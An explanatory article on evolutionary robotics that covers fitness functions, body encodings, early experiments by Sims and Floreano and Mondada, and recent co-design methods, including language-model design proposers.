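# Robots designed by selection: how automated design compares with human engineering, and the unintended behaviour it produces

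## How can selection design a robot?

Evolutionary robotics is a way of designing robots by trial, selection and inheritance. A computer generates a set of candidate designs, tests each one at a task, and replaces the poor performers with altered copies of the better ones. It repeats this for tens or thousands of rounds. People set the task and supply the building blocks, but nobody draws up the final design. *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1992) traces the discussion of such methods for real robots back to a workshop in 1987. Working robots followed in the early 1990s.

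The field takes most of its vocabulary from biology. A *genotype* is the stored description of a design, usually a string of numbers or symbols, which the computer copies and alters. The *phenotype* is the resulting robot, simulated or physical. An *encoding* is the rule that turns a genotype into a phenotype; under a very simple encoding, the third number in the string might be the length of the left leg. A robot's *morphology* is its body, meaning the parts, their shapes and how they join. Its *controller* is the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A genotype can describe the morphology, the controller or both. The *fitness function* is the formula that scores each design and so determines which ones survive. *Mutation* changes a genotype at random in one or a few places, and *crossover* combines pieces of two parents' genotypes to make a child's.

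### The loop, and a small example

Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, give a simple version of the procedure in seven steps, which come to this:

1. Create a population of genotypes, usually at random.
2. Build or simulate the robot that each genotype describes, let it attempt the task, and record its fitness.
3. Draw two parents by lot, with better odds for the fitter genotypes.
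4. Make offspring from them by crossover, normally with some mutation, and set the offspring aside.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough offspring for a new population.
6. Replace the old population with the new one.
7. Stop if the stopping rule says so. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Many versions also carry the best few designs over unchanged, so that a good one cannot vanish by bad luck.

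Take an imaginary walker with two legs, in a simulator far cruder than any real one. Its genotype is four numbers: leg length in centimetres, reach (the length of a step as a share of leg length), steps per second, and lag (how far the right leg trails the left, as a share of a full cycle). Leg length is morphology and the other three numbers make up the controller. At a lag of 0.5 the legs alternate perfectly; at 0 they move together and the walker gets nowhere. Fitness is the distance travelled in ten seconds:

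distance = 10 × leg length × reach × steps per second × (1 − 2 × |lag − 0.5|)

If leg length times steps per second is more than 50, the walker topples after two seconds, so 2 replaces 10 in the formula. The first generation consists of six random genotypes.

| Walker | Leg length (cm) | Reach | Steps per second | Lag | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 144 |
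| C | 10 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 120 |
| D | 40 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 64 (fell) |
| E | 25 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| F | 15 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 36 |

The computer keeps B and C and deletes the other four. Crossover cuts both survivors' genotypes in the middle and swaps the halves, which gives G and H. Mutation produces two more children, I and J. Child I is a copy of B with its lag changed from 0.4 to 0.5, and child J is a copy of C with its legs lengthened from 10 to 14 cm.

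| Walker | Origin | Leg length (cm) | Reach | Steps per second | Lag | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | survivor | 30 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 144 |
| C | survivor | 10 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 120 |
| G | crossover of B and C | 30 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 48 (fell) |
| H | crossover of C and B | 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 72 |
| I | mutation of B | 30 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 180 |
| J | mutation of C | 14 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 168 |

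The average distance has risen from 72 cm to 122 cm, and the best from 144 cm to 180 cm. G fell over even though both its parents walked well, because B's long legs cannot handle C's quick step. The computer doesn't record that reason and drops G only because its distance was 48 cm. I and J become the next parents, and a child with J's reach and everything else from I would cover 270 cm.

In the first table, D fell over after two seconds but still outscored A, which walked the whole time, because the formula measures only distance.

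### Design without an explanation

To design a robot, selection needs a way to produce variants and a way to rank them. An engineer improving a walking robot would normally start with an explanation of why walking robots fall, divide the machine into parts that can be worked on separately, and predict the effect of a change before making it, but selection requires none of these steps.

The founders of the field thought this was its main attraction. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, expected controllers to become prohibitively difficult to design by hand as robots took on more complex behaviour. Husbands and colleagues explained that people are good at building very complicated systems when they can split them into nearly insulated modules, but much worse when every module affects the others. A robot's body, sensors and controller all affect one another.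 Harvey and colleagues argued in 1992 that with an evolutionary method one may not have to analyse how a controller works, as long as one can judge how well the robot behaves. They cautioned that a more complex controller would need a longer history of selection.

This claim about the limits of human engineers was a conjecture, and the experiments of the time could not settle it because they used small networks and easy tasks. Nobody can guarantee, either, that the method's search will reach the best design, or say when it will.

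Reinforcement learning also improves a robot by trial and error, but it usually trains one controller for one fixed body. The robot collects rewards as it acts, and the learning algorithm adjusts the controller so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An evolutionary algorithm compares many designs and needs only a single score for each at the end of its trial. Because it doesn't use information about which action earned the score, a mutation can change the robot's body, for example by adding a leg.

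The two approaches overlap. Many evolutionary experiments also leave the body unchanged, and researchers can combine evolution with learning. In *Evolutionary Robotics*, a survey of experiments on real robots, Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008) describe an experiment in which the genotype held a learning rule for each connection of a neural network, and the network then changed its connection strengths while the robot drove around.

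### The first evolved creatures and robots

The best-known early demonstration took place entirely in simulation. In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, evolved the bodies and nervous systems of simulated creatures together. As he explains in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, he selected them for swimming, walking, jumping, following, or competing with each other for a green cube.

In his encoding, the genotype is a graph, a set of nodes with connections between them. Each node specifies the dimensions of one rigid block, the type of joint that attaches it to its parent, and how far that joint can turn. Each connection gives the position, angle and scale at which a further block attaches. To grow a creature, the program starts at a root node and follows the connections. If a node connects back to itself, the program builds the same block several times, which produces a segmented tail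 or spine. Two connections to the same node produce a pair of limbs, one of which can be a mirror image of the other.

Each node contains a second, smaller graph that describes local nerve circuitry. This circuitry takes in readings of joint angle, contact and light, passes them through units that each compute one of 23 functions (sums, thresholds, oscillators and so on), and sends the results to the joints as forces. Because the circuitry is part of the node, every copy of a limb has its own working controller. A mutation to one node therefore changes all the limbs that come from it, and the creature stays symmetrical.

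Sims typically used populations of 300 and kept the best fifth in each generation. Mutation of a single parent produced 40% of the offspring, crossover produced 30%, and grafting, which attaches part of one parent's graph to the other's, produced 30%. He measured swimming fitness by distance from the starting point, so that a creature gained nothing by going in circles, and gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, so that a single initial push would not be enough. For walking, he first let each body collapse into a stable heap, because a tall creature could otherwise pick up speed just by falling over. Even so, Sims later released a reel of "bloopers" showing creatures that had scored well in ways he had not intended.

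Sims's runs of 50 to 100 generations produced paddlers with symmetrical flippers, water snakes, inchworms and hoppers, and different runs on the same task often produced quite different bodies. A hundred generations took about three hours on a 32-processor Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer of the day. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, an account of a later project, reports Sims's remark that the physics simulation used to test the creatures took more than 95% of the computing. Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* reports that several groups had since reproduced his results on ordinary PCs.

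Meanwhile others were evolving controllers for physical machines. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran the whole process on a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 mm across with eight infrared proximity sensors, six at the front and two at the back. It drove around a looped corridor in a box of about 80 by 50 cm while a workstation a few rooms away ran the algorithm. The body was fixed, and so was the layout of the neural network, eight inputs feeding two motor outputs. The genotype held the strengths of the connections and the thresholds. The fitness function was

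Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv the difference between their signed speeds and i the reading of the most active proximity sensor, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the three terms multiply, a zero in any of them wipes out the score. A robot that stands still has V = 0. One that spins on the spot at full speed has Δv = 1, and one pressed against a wall has i close to 1.

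Each of the 80 individuals in a generation had 80 motor actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds, followed by five seconds of random driving so that the next would not start from the same position. A generation therefore took about 39 minutes. The best individuals in the earliest generations moved straight ahead at about 2 mm per second, while most of the others spun in place. By around the 50th generation, the best were doing smooth laps without touching the walls. They drove with the six-sensor side in front, although the round body could go equally well either way. They also never went faster than 48 mm per second, even though the motors allowed 80 and nobody had programmed a lower limit. Floreano and Mondada attribute this speed to the 300-millisecond gap between sensor readings, because in a corridor that narrow a faster robot would hit the wall before detecting it.

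They compared the evolved controllers with a Braitenberg vehicle, a standard hand-made design that connects sensors to motors so that the robot veers away from obstacles. This design stalls when the left and right sensors are equally active. The evolved controllers did not stall, because feedback between their motor outputs made each movement depend partly on earlier ones. This is a real advantage, but the hand-made design was very simple, and people had already solved the task.

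*Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) describes a robot evolved at the University of Sussex to use vision. The robot hung from a gantry whose motors moved it as if it had two wheels, and its camera pointed at a rotating mirror. The controller received only the average brightness of three circular patches of the image. The genotype set the size and position of those patches as well as the wiring of the network, so a small part of the robot's morphology evolved too. Each generation of 30 individuals took about an hour and a half.

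Two runs from random genotypes made little progress in 15 generations. The researchers then picked one individual from a random population because its behaviour seemed "interesting", and filled the population with its clones. From these, good controllers appeared in fewer than ten generations. The researchers made the task harder in stages, each with its own fitness function. The robot had to approach a white strip 150 cm wide, then one 22 cm wide, then a triangle while ignoring a rectangle. One controller evolved for the narrow strip could also follow a moving white cylinder, which nobody had selected for. A software error had turned one of its network's touch-sensor inputs into a source of random noise, which helped drive the turning movement that brought the target into view. Harvey and colleagues believed that theirs were the first visually guided behaviours evolved in the real world,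 but warned that they had too few runs to make any statistical claim about the staged approach.

*Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* describes how Floreano and Mondada later evolved a Khepera that returned to its battery charger. Meyer and colleagues note that the fitness function rewarded speed and obstacle avoidance and had no term for the charger. Robots that recharged ran longer and so had more time to score. By 2000 the field had a textbook, by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano.

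### What the designer still chooses

Floreano, in *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics*, describes robots that develop their own skills "without human intervention". This is true within a run, but people make many decisions outside the run, and the Sussex group openly called its own method human-directed evolution.

Researchers choose the parts that selection can use. Sims's creatures consist of rectangular blocks because he allowed nothing else, so selection could not have given one a wheel. Harvey and colleagues wanted to evolve networks of very simple units because high-level building blocks bring the designer's prejudices into the search and rule out solutions the designer has not thought of. Researchers also chose the Khepera, because most robots of the time would have broken down during weeks of driving into walls.

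Researchers also choose where to test the designs. A simulator is usually faster than a physical test, but a design can come to depend on the simulator's errors and then fail when built. Designs can also come to depend on the conditions of a physical test. At Sussex, controllers evolved in daylight did badly under artificial light at night until the researchers screened the gantry.

Choosing the score takes the most care, because it has to capture everything the designer wants. The Sussex group judged each robot only by the worst of its four trials, because an average would have let a controller do well thanks to one lucky starting position.

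Someone also has to decide when to stop, because the loop has no natural end. Sims usually stopped after 50 to 100 generations and inspected the winners. Floreano and Mondada stopped at 100. When they continued to 200, the robots still did not use their full speed.

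## Which search methods design bodies and controllers today?

Sims evolved bodies and controllers together in 1994, and for a long time faster computers did little to improve on his results. Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*, counted an average of about six segments per creature in the figures Sims published, and noted that later surveys of evolved robots show no clear increase in size or complexity. Strgar and Kriegman (2025), in *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, make the same complaint about the three decades since Sims's work. Most methods in use today aim to get past this plateau. Some change how a genotype describes a body, some allow a new body more time before rejecting it, and the most recent use a language model to generate designs.

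### Four ways to describe a body

The encoding determines which bodies a search can reach and how much of a body one mutation changes.

A direct encoding lists every part. In Evolution Gym (EvoGym), a two-dimensional simulator that several of the studies below use, a soft robot is a grid of small squares called voxels. Each voxel is empty, rigid, soft, or one of two kinds of actuator, which expand and contract either horizontally or vertically. A 5 × 5 robot therefore has a genotype of 25 entries with five options each, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁷ combinations, though many do not form a connected robot. Direct encodings are easy to program, and each mutation has a small, local effect. But lengthening two legs by the same amount takes several separate mutations, and the robot may limp until all of them have occurred.

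A grammar is a set of rules for building a body. Each rule replaces one part with a larger arrangement of parts; for example, "a body becomes a segment followed by a body" or "a leg becomes an upper link, a knee and a lower link". The genotype is the sequence of rules to apply, and a mutation adds, removes or swaps a rule. No rule produces a leg detached from the body, so the search never spends time on one. Some grammars, such as the "feasible grammar" of *Panini* (2026), also aim to exclude designs that nobody could build.

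A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small neural network that takes the position of one voxel in the body and outputs what belongs there. The program runs it once for every position in the grid. In the version that Cheney and colleagues used, one output determines whether the voxel exists and another whether it is muscle or passive tissue. The units inside the network compute functions such as sines, squares and absolute values, which produce regular features. The absolute value of the left-right coordinate is the same on both sides, so a unit that computes it tends to make the body symmetrical. A sine of the front-back coordinate repeats a feature along the body. Mutation adds or removes units and connections, changes the strength of a connection, or swaps one function for another, so a single change can reshape every leg at once. The same network can also produce a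 coarse robot of 5 × 5 × 5 voxels or a finer one of 10 × 10 × 10.

People choose the functions in a CPPN, but a neural network can also learn an encoding from examples. The usual tool is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. One compresses a body into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the body from that list. After training, a small change to the numbers gives a new body that resembles the ones in the training set. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, MorphVAE. It fits the autoencoder to the best bodies found so far, samples new candidates from it, and refits it after each round of selection. A search that uses a learned encoding tries few useless bodies, but it may also drift back towards kinds of body it has already tried.

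### Why good bodies get thrown away

A better encoding does not remove the main difficulty of co-design, which is that nobody can judge a body without a controller. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, a survey of the field, write the problem as one optimisation inside another:

ω* = the body ω that maximises R(π*, ω)

π* = the controller π that maximises R(π, ω) for that body

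A body and controller share one fitness score. An outer search looks for the best body, and an inner search must find the best controller for each body the outer search considers. Completing the inner search for every body takes a great deal of computation, so most methods cut it short.

The crudest shortcut is to mutate the body, keep the old controller and score the result immediately. Cheney and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain what goes wrong. A four-legged robot has a controller that contracts each hip muscle with just enough force to swing the leg forward. A mutation then lengthens the legs, which should help by allowing longer strides, but the controller still applies the old force, which is too weak to move the heavier legs. The robot stumbles, scores badly and disappears from the population. If every promising change to the body fails this way, the search gets stuck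 with the body its controller was first adapted to.

Their remedy, *morphological innovation protection*, needs only a counter and a different rule for deletion:

1. Give each robot an age, which is the number of generations since its body last changed.
2. Make each child by mutating either the body or the controller, with equal odds, but never both.
3. If the body changed, set the child's age to zero. If only the controller changed, the age keeps counting.
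4. Delete a robot only if another one performs better and has a lower age.

A new robot therefore competes only with robots whose controllers have had no more time to adapt than its own, so a long-established champion cannot displace it. Researchers don't have to decide in advance how long this protection should last.

Cheney and colleagues tested whether it helps to protect new bodies while their controllers adapt to them. They used simulated soft robots of up to 125 voxels, selected for the distance they travelled, and ran each method 30 times for 5,000 generations. The best robots covered 21.7 voxel lengths on average without protection and 32.0 with it. Part of that gain could have come from keeping a more varied population, so the researchers also tried protecting new controllers while the bodies adapted to them. Those robots covered 22.0 voxel lengths, which is not a significant improvement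 on no protection. New bodies in particular seem to need the extra time.

With protection, a child that started out worse than its parent later overtook it about 77 times per run, compared with 1.4 times without. In the unprotected runs, the overall shape of the body hardly changed after generation 50. In a harder test, where the controllers responded to sensors, the robots travelled 31.3 voxel lengths with protection and 13.9 without, although only a version of protection that ignored small changes to the body reached the higher distance. All of these robots were soft and simulated. Cheney and colleagues expected rigid robots to need more protection, because adding a limb would also mean changing the structure of the controller.

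### How long should a new body get to learn?

Many researchers now train a fresh controller for every body with reinforcement learning. This removes the mismatch with an old controller but leaves a milder version of the same problem, because they usually stop the training early to save time. Song and colleagues examined what early stopping does to selection. They describe the learning curve of a body x as

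f(x, C) = A × tanh(α × C / C*) + ε

C is the number of training iterations so far, and C* is the number at which training is complete, set here at 3,000. A is the performance the body eventually approaches, called its true potential. α measures how fast the body approaches A, and ε is noise. The function tanh rises steeply from zero and then flattens towards 1.

Suppose one body has a maximum score of A = 6 and a learning speed of α = 3, and another has A = 10 and α = 1. After 1,000 iterations, the first scores about 4.6 and the second 3.2. After 3,000, the first scores 6.0 and the second 7.6. A search that stops training at 1,000 iterations, a common setting, would discard the second body even though it scores higher with more training.

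Whether this matters in practice depends on how often fast learners are also good ones. Among 250 high-performing bodies on a carrying task, Song and colleagues found almost no correlation between α and A (0.05). They also found that shorter training made selection favour fast learners, and that this preference grew over the generations.

Their 2026 algorithm, AdaControl, checks for this preference in every generation:

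1. Train the controllers of the whole population for 500 iterations.
2. Pick the survivors provisionally.
3. Estimate α for every robot from its learning curve so far, and divide the survivors' average by the population's average.
4. If the ratio is above 1.1, train everyone for another 100 iterations and go back to step 2, up to a limit of 2,000.
5. Otherwise make the selection final and mutate the survivors.

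Innovation protection shields individual new designs, whereas AdaControl lengthens the trial for every design when the result looks skewed. On three EvoGym tasks, AdaControl used an average of 584 to 1,064 iterations per body, 65–81% fewer than training every body for 3,000 iterations, and the best bodies were about as good. But Song and colleagues chose the 1.1 threshold by trying six values on the same three tasks, so a new task might need its own threshold, and searching for it would use up some of the savings.

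In 2021 Gupta and colleagues reported that simulated robots evolved bodies that learned faster and faster, and many researchers have taken this as a general tendency of evolution. Song and colleagues argue that it is a by-product of stopping training too soon. Their soft robots show the effect under short training and largely lose it under long training. But Gupta and colleagues used rigid robots, so the evidence against the original result remains indirect until someone repeats that experiment with longer training.

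### MAP-Elites: keeping the best of each kind

Another way to stop a search from settling too early is to keep designs because they are different. This is the idea of quality-diversity search. Its standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015:

1. Choose a few features that distinguish designs, such as height and weight, and divide each into ranges. Together the ranges form a grid of cells.
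2. Create some random designs and test them. Put each one in the cell that matches its features, and keep only the fittest in each cell.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its design and mutate the copy.
4. Test the copy, and measure its features to find its cell.
5. If that cell is empty, or if the copy is fitter than the design already there, put the copy in. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the computing budget runs out.

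The search returns the whole map. A tall, slow robot stays in it as long as no other tall robot of the same weight is faster, and its descendants may be fast robots of another kind.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used such a map to help a robot recover from damage. The robot had six legs, 18 motors and a fixed body, so the search varied only its gait, which was described by 36 numbers. The features were the share of time each leg spent on the ground, with five levels per leg, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The search filled about 13,000 of them with working gaits. It simulated millions of gaits, but only once, before the robot went into use.

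When the robot slows down, it tries the gait that the map predicts will be fastest, without first diagnosing the damage, and measures its real speed with an onboard camera. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then corrects the prediction for that gait and, by a smaller amount, for similar gaits. The robot keeps testing gaits until one reaches 90% of the best speed that the corrected map predicts.

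Cully and colleagues ran 240 trials of this procedure on the physical robot and compared it with a classic hand-designed gait that moves the legs in alternating groups of three.

| Condition of the robot | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median after adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
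| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight test walks. The slowest cases took a little over two minutes. A robot arm tested with each of 14 different faults usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

The damage rows compare evolved gaits with a hand-designed gait that was made for an intact robot and could not adjust, so they don't show how evolved gaits compare with the best an engineer could do for a broken robot. The undamaged row is a fairer comparison, and there the robot was about a third faster with the evolved gait. When Cully and colleagues ran the same kind of statistical search directly on the 36 numbers, without the map, it found no working gaits.

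### Following a slope instead of guessing

Ordinary mutation changes a design at random. Testing the new design shows whether the change helped, but not which change to try next. If a list of numbers describes the design, a computer can do better by estimating the slope of the fitness function, which is how much fitness changes when each number changes slightly.

*Evolution strategies* estimate the slope from many mutants at once. (The name also covers older algorithms that simply keep the best mutants.) The estimate is

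∇J(θ) ≈ (1 / (n × σ)) × Σᵢ F(θ + σεᵢ) × εᵢ

θ is the list of numbers that describes the current design, and n is the number of mutants. Each εᵢ is a list of random numbers of the same length, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. σ sets the size of the mutations, so θ + σεᵢ is mutant number i, and F is its fitness. Σᵢ adds up the results for all the mutants. J(θ) is the average fitness of mutants around θ, and ∇J(θ) is the direction in which that average rises fastest. In effect, the formula takes an average of all the mutations, weighted by how well each one scored. The computer moves θ a small step in that direction and starts again.

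For example, walker B from the previous section has 30 cm legs and covers 144 cm. If only the leg length varies, with σ = 2 and random numbers of +1 and −1 for two mutants, their legs are 32 and 28 cm long and they cover 153.6 and 134.4 cm. The estimate is (153.6 − 134.4) / (2 × 2) = 4.8, so each extra centimetre of leg should add 4.8 cm of distance. With σ = 4, the legs are 34 and 26 cm long. The longer-legged mutant now topples and covers only 32.6 cm, against 124.8 cm for the other, and the estimate becomes −11.5. The larger mutations show that B is close to falling over. A real search would use many more mutants and vary all the numbers together.

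Evolution strategies need only a score from the simulator, and different computers can test the mutated designs at the same time. But each design has to be a fixed-length list of numbers, so this method cannot add a leg.

A *differentiable simulator* calculates the slope directly. An ordinary simulator works out the robot's next state from its current state, its motor commands and its body, and repeats this for thousands of small time steps. A differentiable one also keeps track of how each result depends on each input. After the run, it works backwards from the final score and applies the chain rule of calculus at every step. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the contribution of one step is

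(∂L / ∂sₜ₊₁) × (∂F / ∂ω)

L is the loss, a number that is lower when the robot does better. The state after the step is sₜ₊₁, F here is the simulator's rule for computing that state, and ω is the body. Adding up every step's contribution shows how the loss changes with each measurement of the body. The same calculation works for the controller.

With one simulated run and one backward pass, a gradient-based search can calculate which way to change hundreds of thousands of numbers in a design, and by how much. Blind mutation would need a separate trial for each change. One gradient-based search designed a walking robot in seconds.

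However, the slope is only valid close to the current design. For walker B, a differentiable simulator would return a slope of exactly 4.8, but that number wouldn't show that the robot topples once its legs are longer than 33 cm. Adding or removing a part has no slope in most encodings, because they can't represent a fraction of a part. A search still needs mutation, or something like it, to make those changes.

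### One controller for ten million bodies

Strgar and Kriegman (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) combined the two approaches, using gradients to train a controller and evolution to change the body. Before the search began, they trained one controller on a huge variety of bodies, so that any new body could be tested straight away with a controller that already worked reasonably well. They call this *morphological pretraining*.

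The robots are soft, three-dimensional and directly encoded, with up to 6 × 6 × 4 voxels. Their task is to cross uneven ground towards a light. The simulator turns each voxel into small masses joined by springs. The masses carry light sensors, and the springs act as muscles that change length by up to 20%. The controller is a neural network with an input for each of the 245 possible masses and an output for each of the 1,648 possible springs. If a robot lacks some of these parts, the program sets the corresponding signals to zero.

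In each of 1,400 training steps, the network controlled 8,192 new random bodies on random terrain, and the differentiable simulator computed the gradient for the network's 620,912 parameters. Training took 56 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors and used more than ten million bodies. Afterward, the robots covered 70% of the distance to the light on average.

Strgar and Kriegman then froze the controller and evolved a population of 8,192 bodies. In each generation they made as many offspring as there were parents, three quarters of them by crossover, and kept the better half of the combined group. They call this *zero-shot evolution*, because the controller gets no further training. A hundred generations took 17 minutes and brought the population close to the best possible score. In the first few generations crossover produced more surviving offspring than mutation did, although many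 roboticists leave crossover out because they assume that half of one robot joined to half of another will rarely work.

With the controller frozen, however, the population became more and more uniform, as slightly altered copies of the bodies that best suited the controller came to dominate. Strgar and Kriegman call this *diversity collapse*. To counter it, they gave the controller 60 more training steps on the current population in every generation, starting each time from the pretrained version. Diversity then rose during evolution, even though the fitness function did not reward it.

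The baseline evolved the bodies and trained one shared controller together from scratch. Its population also became uniform, and it took 180 generations and 109 minutes. Evolution with the frozen controller matched or beat the baseline's score by generation 31, and evolution with the extra training did so by generation 6. These counts leave out the 56 minutes of pretraining. The baseline's controller also had only 360 training steps, compared with 1,400 for the pretrained controller, although the baseline's performance had levelled off well before the end.

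The experiment did not compare a shared controller with the usual practice of training a separate one for each body. Song and colleagues still consider that practice the most reliable, because a shared controller tends to favour the bodies it learned to drive first. Diversity collapse supports their concern, and the extra training in each generation partly addresses it. Strgar and Kriegman tested only one task and one material, and built none of the robots.

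### Language models that propose designs

Most random mutations are harmful, and an engineer looking at a robot could often guess which ones. Since 2024, several groups have used large language models to supply such guesses. The search program gives the model a description of the task, the encoding rules and some earlier designs with their scores. The model writes new designs in the same format, and a simulator tests them as usual. AlphaEvolve and similar systems do the same with program code instead of robots.

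*RoboMorph* (Kevin Qiu and colleagues, 2024) and LASeR (Junru Song and colleagues, 2025) both use a large language model to propose robot designs. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp, 2026) describes how they work. In RoboMorph, the model generates bodies inside an evolutionary loop, which are then tested with learned controllers. In LASeR, designs from earlier generations inform the model's next proposals.

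The AdaControl experiments included LASeR as a baseline. An ordinary genetic algorithm with random mutations and adaptive training roughly matched LASeR's best robots on the three EvoGym tasks and found a wider variety of good ones. LASeR trained every controller for a fixed 1,000 iterations, so the two systems differed in how they trained controllers as well as in how they generated designs. Still, Song is the first author of both papers and had no obvious reason to understate LASeR's performance. The result suggests that testing each body fairly can matter as much as generating designs well.

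#### Reusable design skills

Most of these systems lose what they have learned when a run ends. In *When Search Becomes Memory*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Auto-Robotist that records its findings in a library of "skills". Each skill describes a general type of structure, such as a load-bearing frame, and includes rules about what tends to help or harm and the test results behind those rules. In each generation, the language model proposes 15 designs by editing good robots according to a skill, and random mutation produces ten more. After the tests, the model adds skills, revises their rules and merges duplicate skills.

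The researchers compared Auto-Robotist with EvoGym's standard genetic algorithm on seven tasks, testing the same number of robots with each method. They began with 5 × 5 robots and an empty library, then carried the library over to 10 × 10 robots and showed the model the best 5 × 5 robot as a reference. The Auto-Robotist scores below are averages of three runs, and the scoring scale differs from task to task.

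| Task | Genetic algorithm, 5 × 5 | Auto-Robotist, 5 × 5 | Genetic algorithm, 10 × 10 | Auto-Robotist, 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on flat ground | 9.54 | 9.55 | 9.31 | 10.98 |
| Cross a soft bridge | 3.65 | 3.69 | 2.46 | 3.69 |
| Balance | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Carry a box | 6.40 | 8.19 | 1.38 | 7.22 |
| Climb | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Jump | 5.58 | 6.67 | 5.94 | 6.83 |
| Push a box | 8.45 | 8.92 | 8.47 | 8.83 |

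For the small robots, Auto-Robotist shows a large gain over the genetic algorithm only in carrying and jumping. In walking, bridge crossing, climbing and pushing, its lead is no bigger than the standard deviation of its three runs, and Wang, Xu and colleagues do not report the spread of the genetic algorithm's results.

Auto-Robotist's gains are bigger on the large robots, but the comparison is less even because it could draw on its earlier search, while the genetic algorithm started afresh. On the carrying task, enlarging the genetic algorithm's best 5 × 5 robot gave a score of 3.41, compared with the 1.38 the algorithm reached after testing 1,000 large robots. Starting the genetic algorithm from that enlarged robot would have made it a stronger baseline. The library still seems useful, because even without the reference robot, Auto-Robotist scored 5.69 at carrying and also beat the genetic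 algorithm at walking and jumping.

#### Debating designs, and passing controllers on

*Debate2Create* (2025), by Kevin Qiu and Marek Cygan, divides the work between two language-model agents. One proposes changes to the body, and the other writes the reward for training the controller by reinforcement learning. They criticise each other's proposals over several rounds, while other models act as judges. The system decides which pairs of body and reward to keep by their scores in simulation, not by the judges' opinions. It can change the size and shape of the robot's parts but not how they connect.

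Qiu and Cygan tested it on five standard locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They report the highest score among the methods they compared, with gains of up to 3.2 times on Ant, a four-legged robot. Debate improved scores by 18–35% over generating designs in one go with the same amount of computing. The rewards also worked on the original bodies in four of the five tasks, so some of the improvement may come from better training rather than better bodies.

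In *LACE-CRAFT*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran Debate2Create with a newer language model and obtained a much smaller gain on Ant, about 1.2 times the score of the original body with its hand-written reward. Debate2Create trains every new robot from scratch, but their own system, LACE-CRAFT, gives each new robot a copy of the current best robot's controller and trains it further. In every round after the first, six new robots compete with two versions of the current best robot, one unchanged and one with more training.

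When each system tried 30 new designs per search, LACE-CRAFT outscored the rerun of Debate2Create by margins ranging from 6.4% on a two-legged walker to 91.9% on Ant. When Wen and colleagues stopped passing controllers on, scores fell on all five tasks, and by more than half on a swimming robot.

These figures overstate how much better the bodies are. LACE-CRAFT had 34 units of training to Debate2Create's 30, and its winning controller could accumulate training over several rounds. In the Ant search, a new body won the second round by a wide margin, but the gains in the next two rounds came from training the same robot for longer. Each score comes from re-testing a finished controller with three random seeds, so it does not show how much the outcome would vary across repeated searches.

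#### What happens without a simulator in the loop

All of these systems test what the language model proposes, and Wilhelm and colleagues show why they need to. They asked GPT-5.5 to choose the parts for a small quadcopter and a line-following robot directly from catalogues. They could not confirm any of its 30 attempts as feasible under their final engineering models of the two robots. They had better results when the language model helped to write the engineering model, a set of equations and compatibility rules that a person could check and correct. A conventional solver then searched the catalogues for the best combinations. The solver guarantees that its designs satisfy the engineering model, but they may not work in practice if the equations are inaccurate.

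Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, also conclude that language models are still ineffective at designing robots with complex physical interactions. They work on continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like a tentacle, and add critique, human feedback and repeated revision to make the models' proposals physically workable.

### Which of these methods are evolutionary?

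Innovation protection, AdaControl and MAP-Elites are evolutionary in the strict sense, because all three select among many designs and make altered copies of the ones they keep. The search for bodies in morphological pretraining is also evolutionary, although gradients train the controller. RoboMorph, LASeR and Auto-Robotist qualify too, because they still select among a set of designs and their descendants. A language model makes some or all of the mutations in these systems, so the variation is no longer blind.

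Evolution strategies are a borderline case. They mutate designs and score them, but merge all the mutants into a single update, so no mutant has descendants of its own. Debate2Create and LACE-CRAFT are also borderline. Both keep their best designs and use them to inform the next proposals, but the language model can write a new design instead of altering a copy. LACE-CRAFT comes closer because its new robots inherit a controller.

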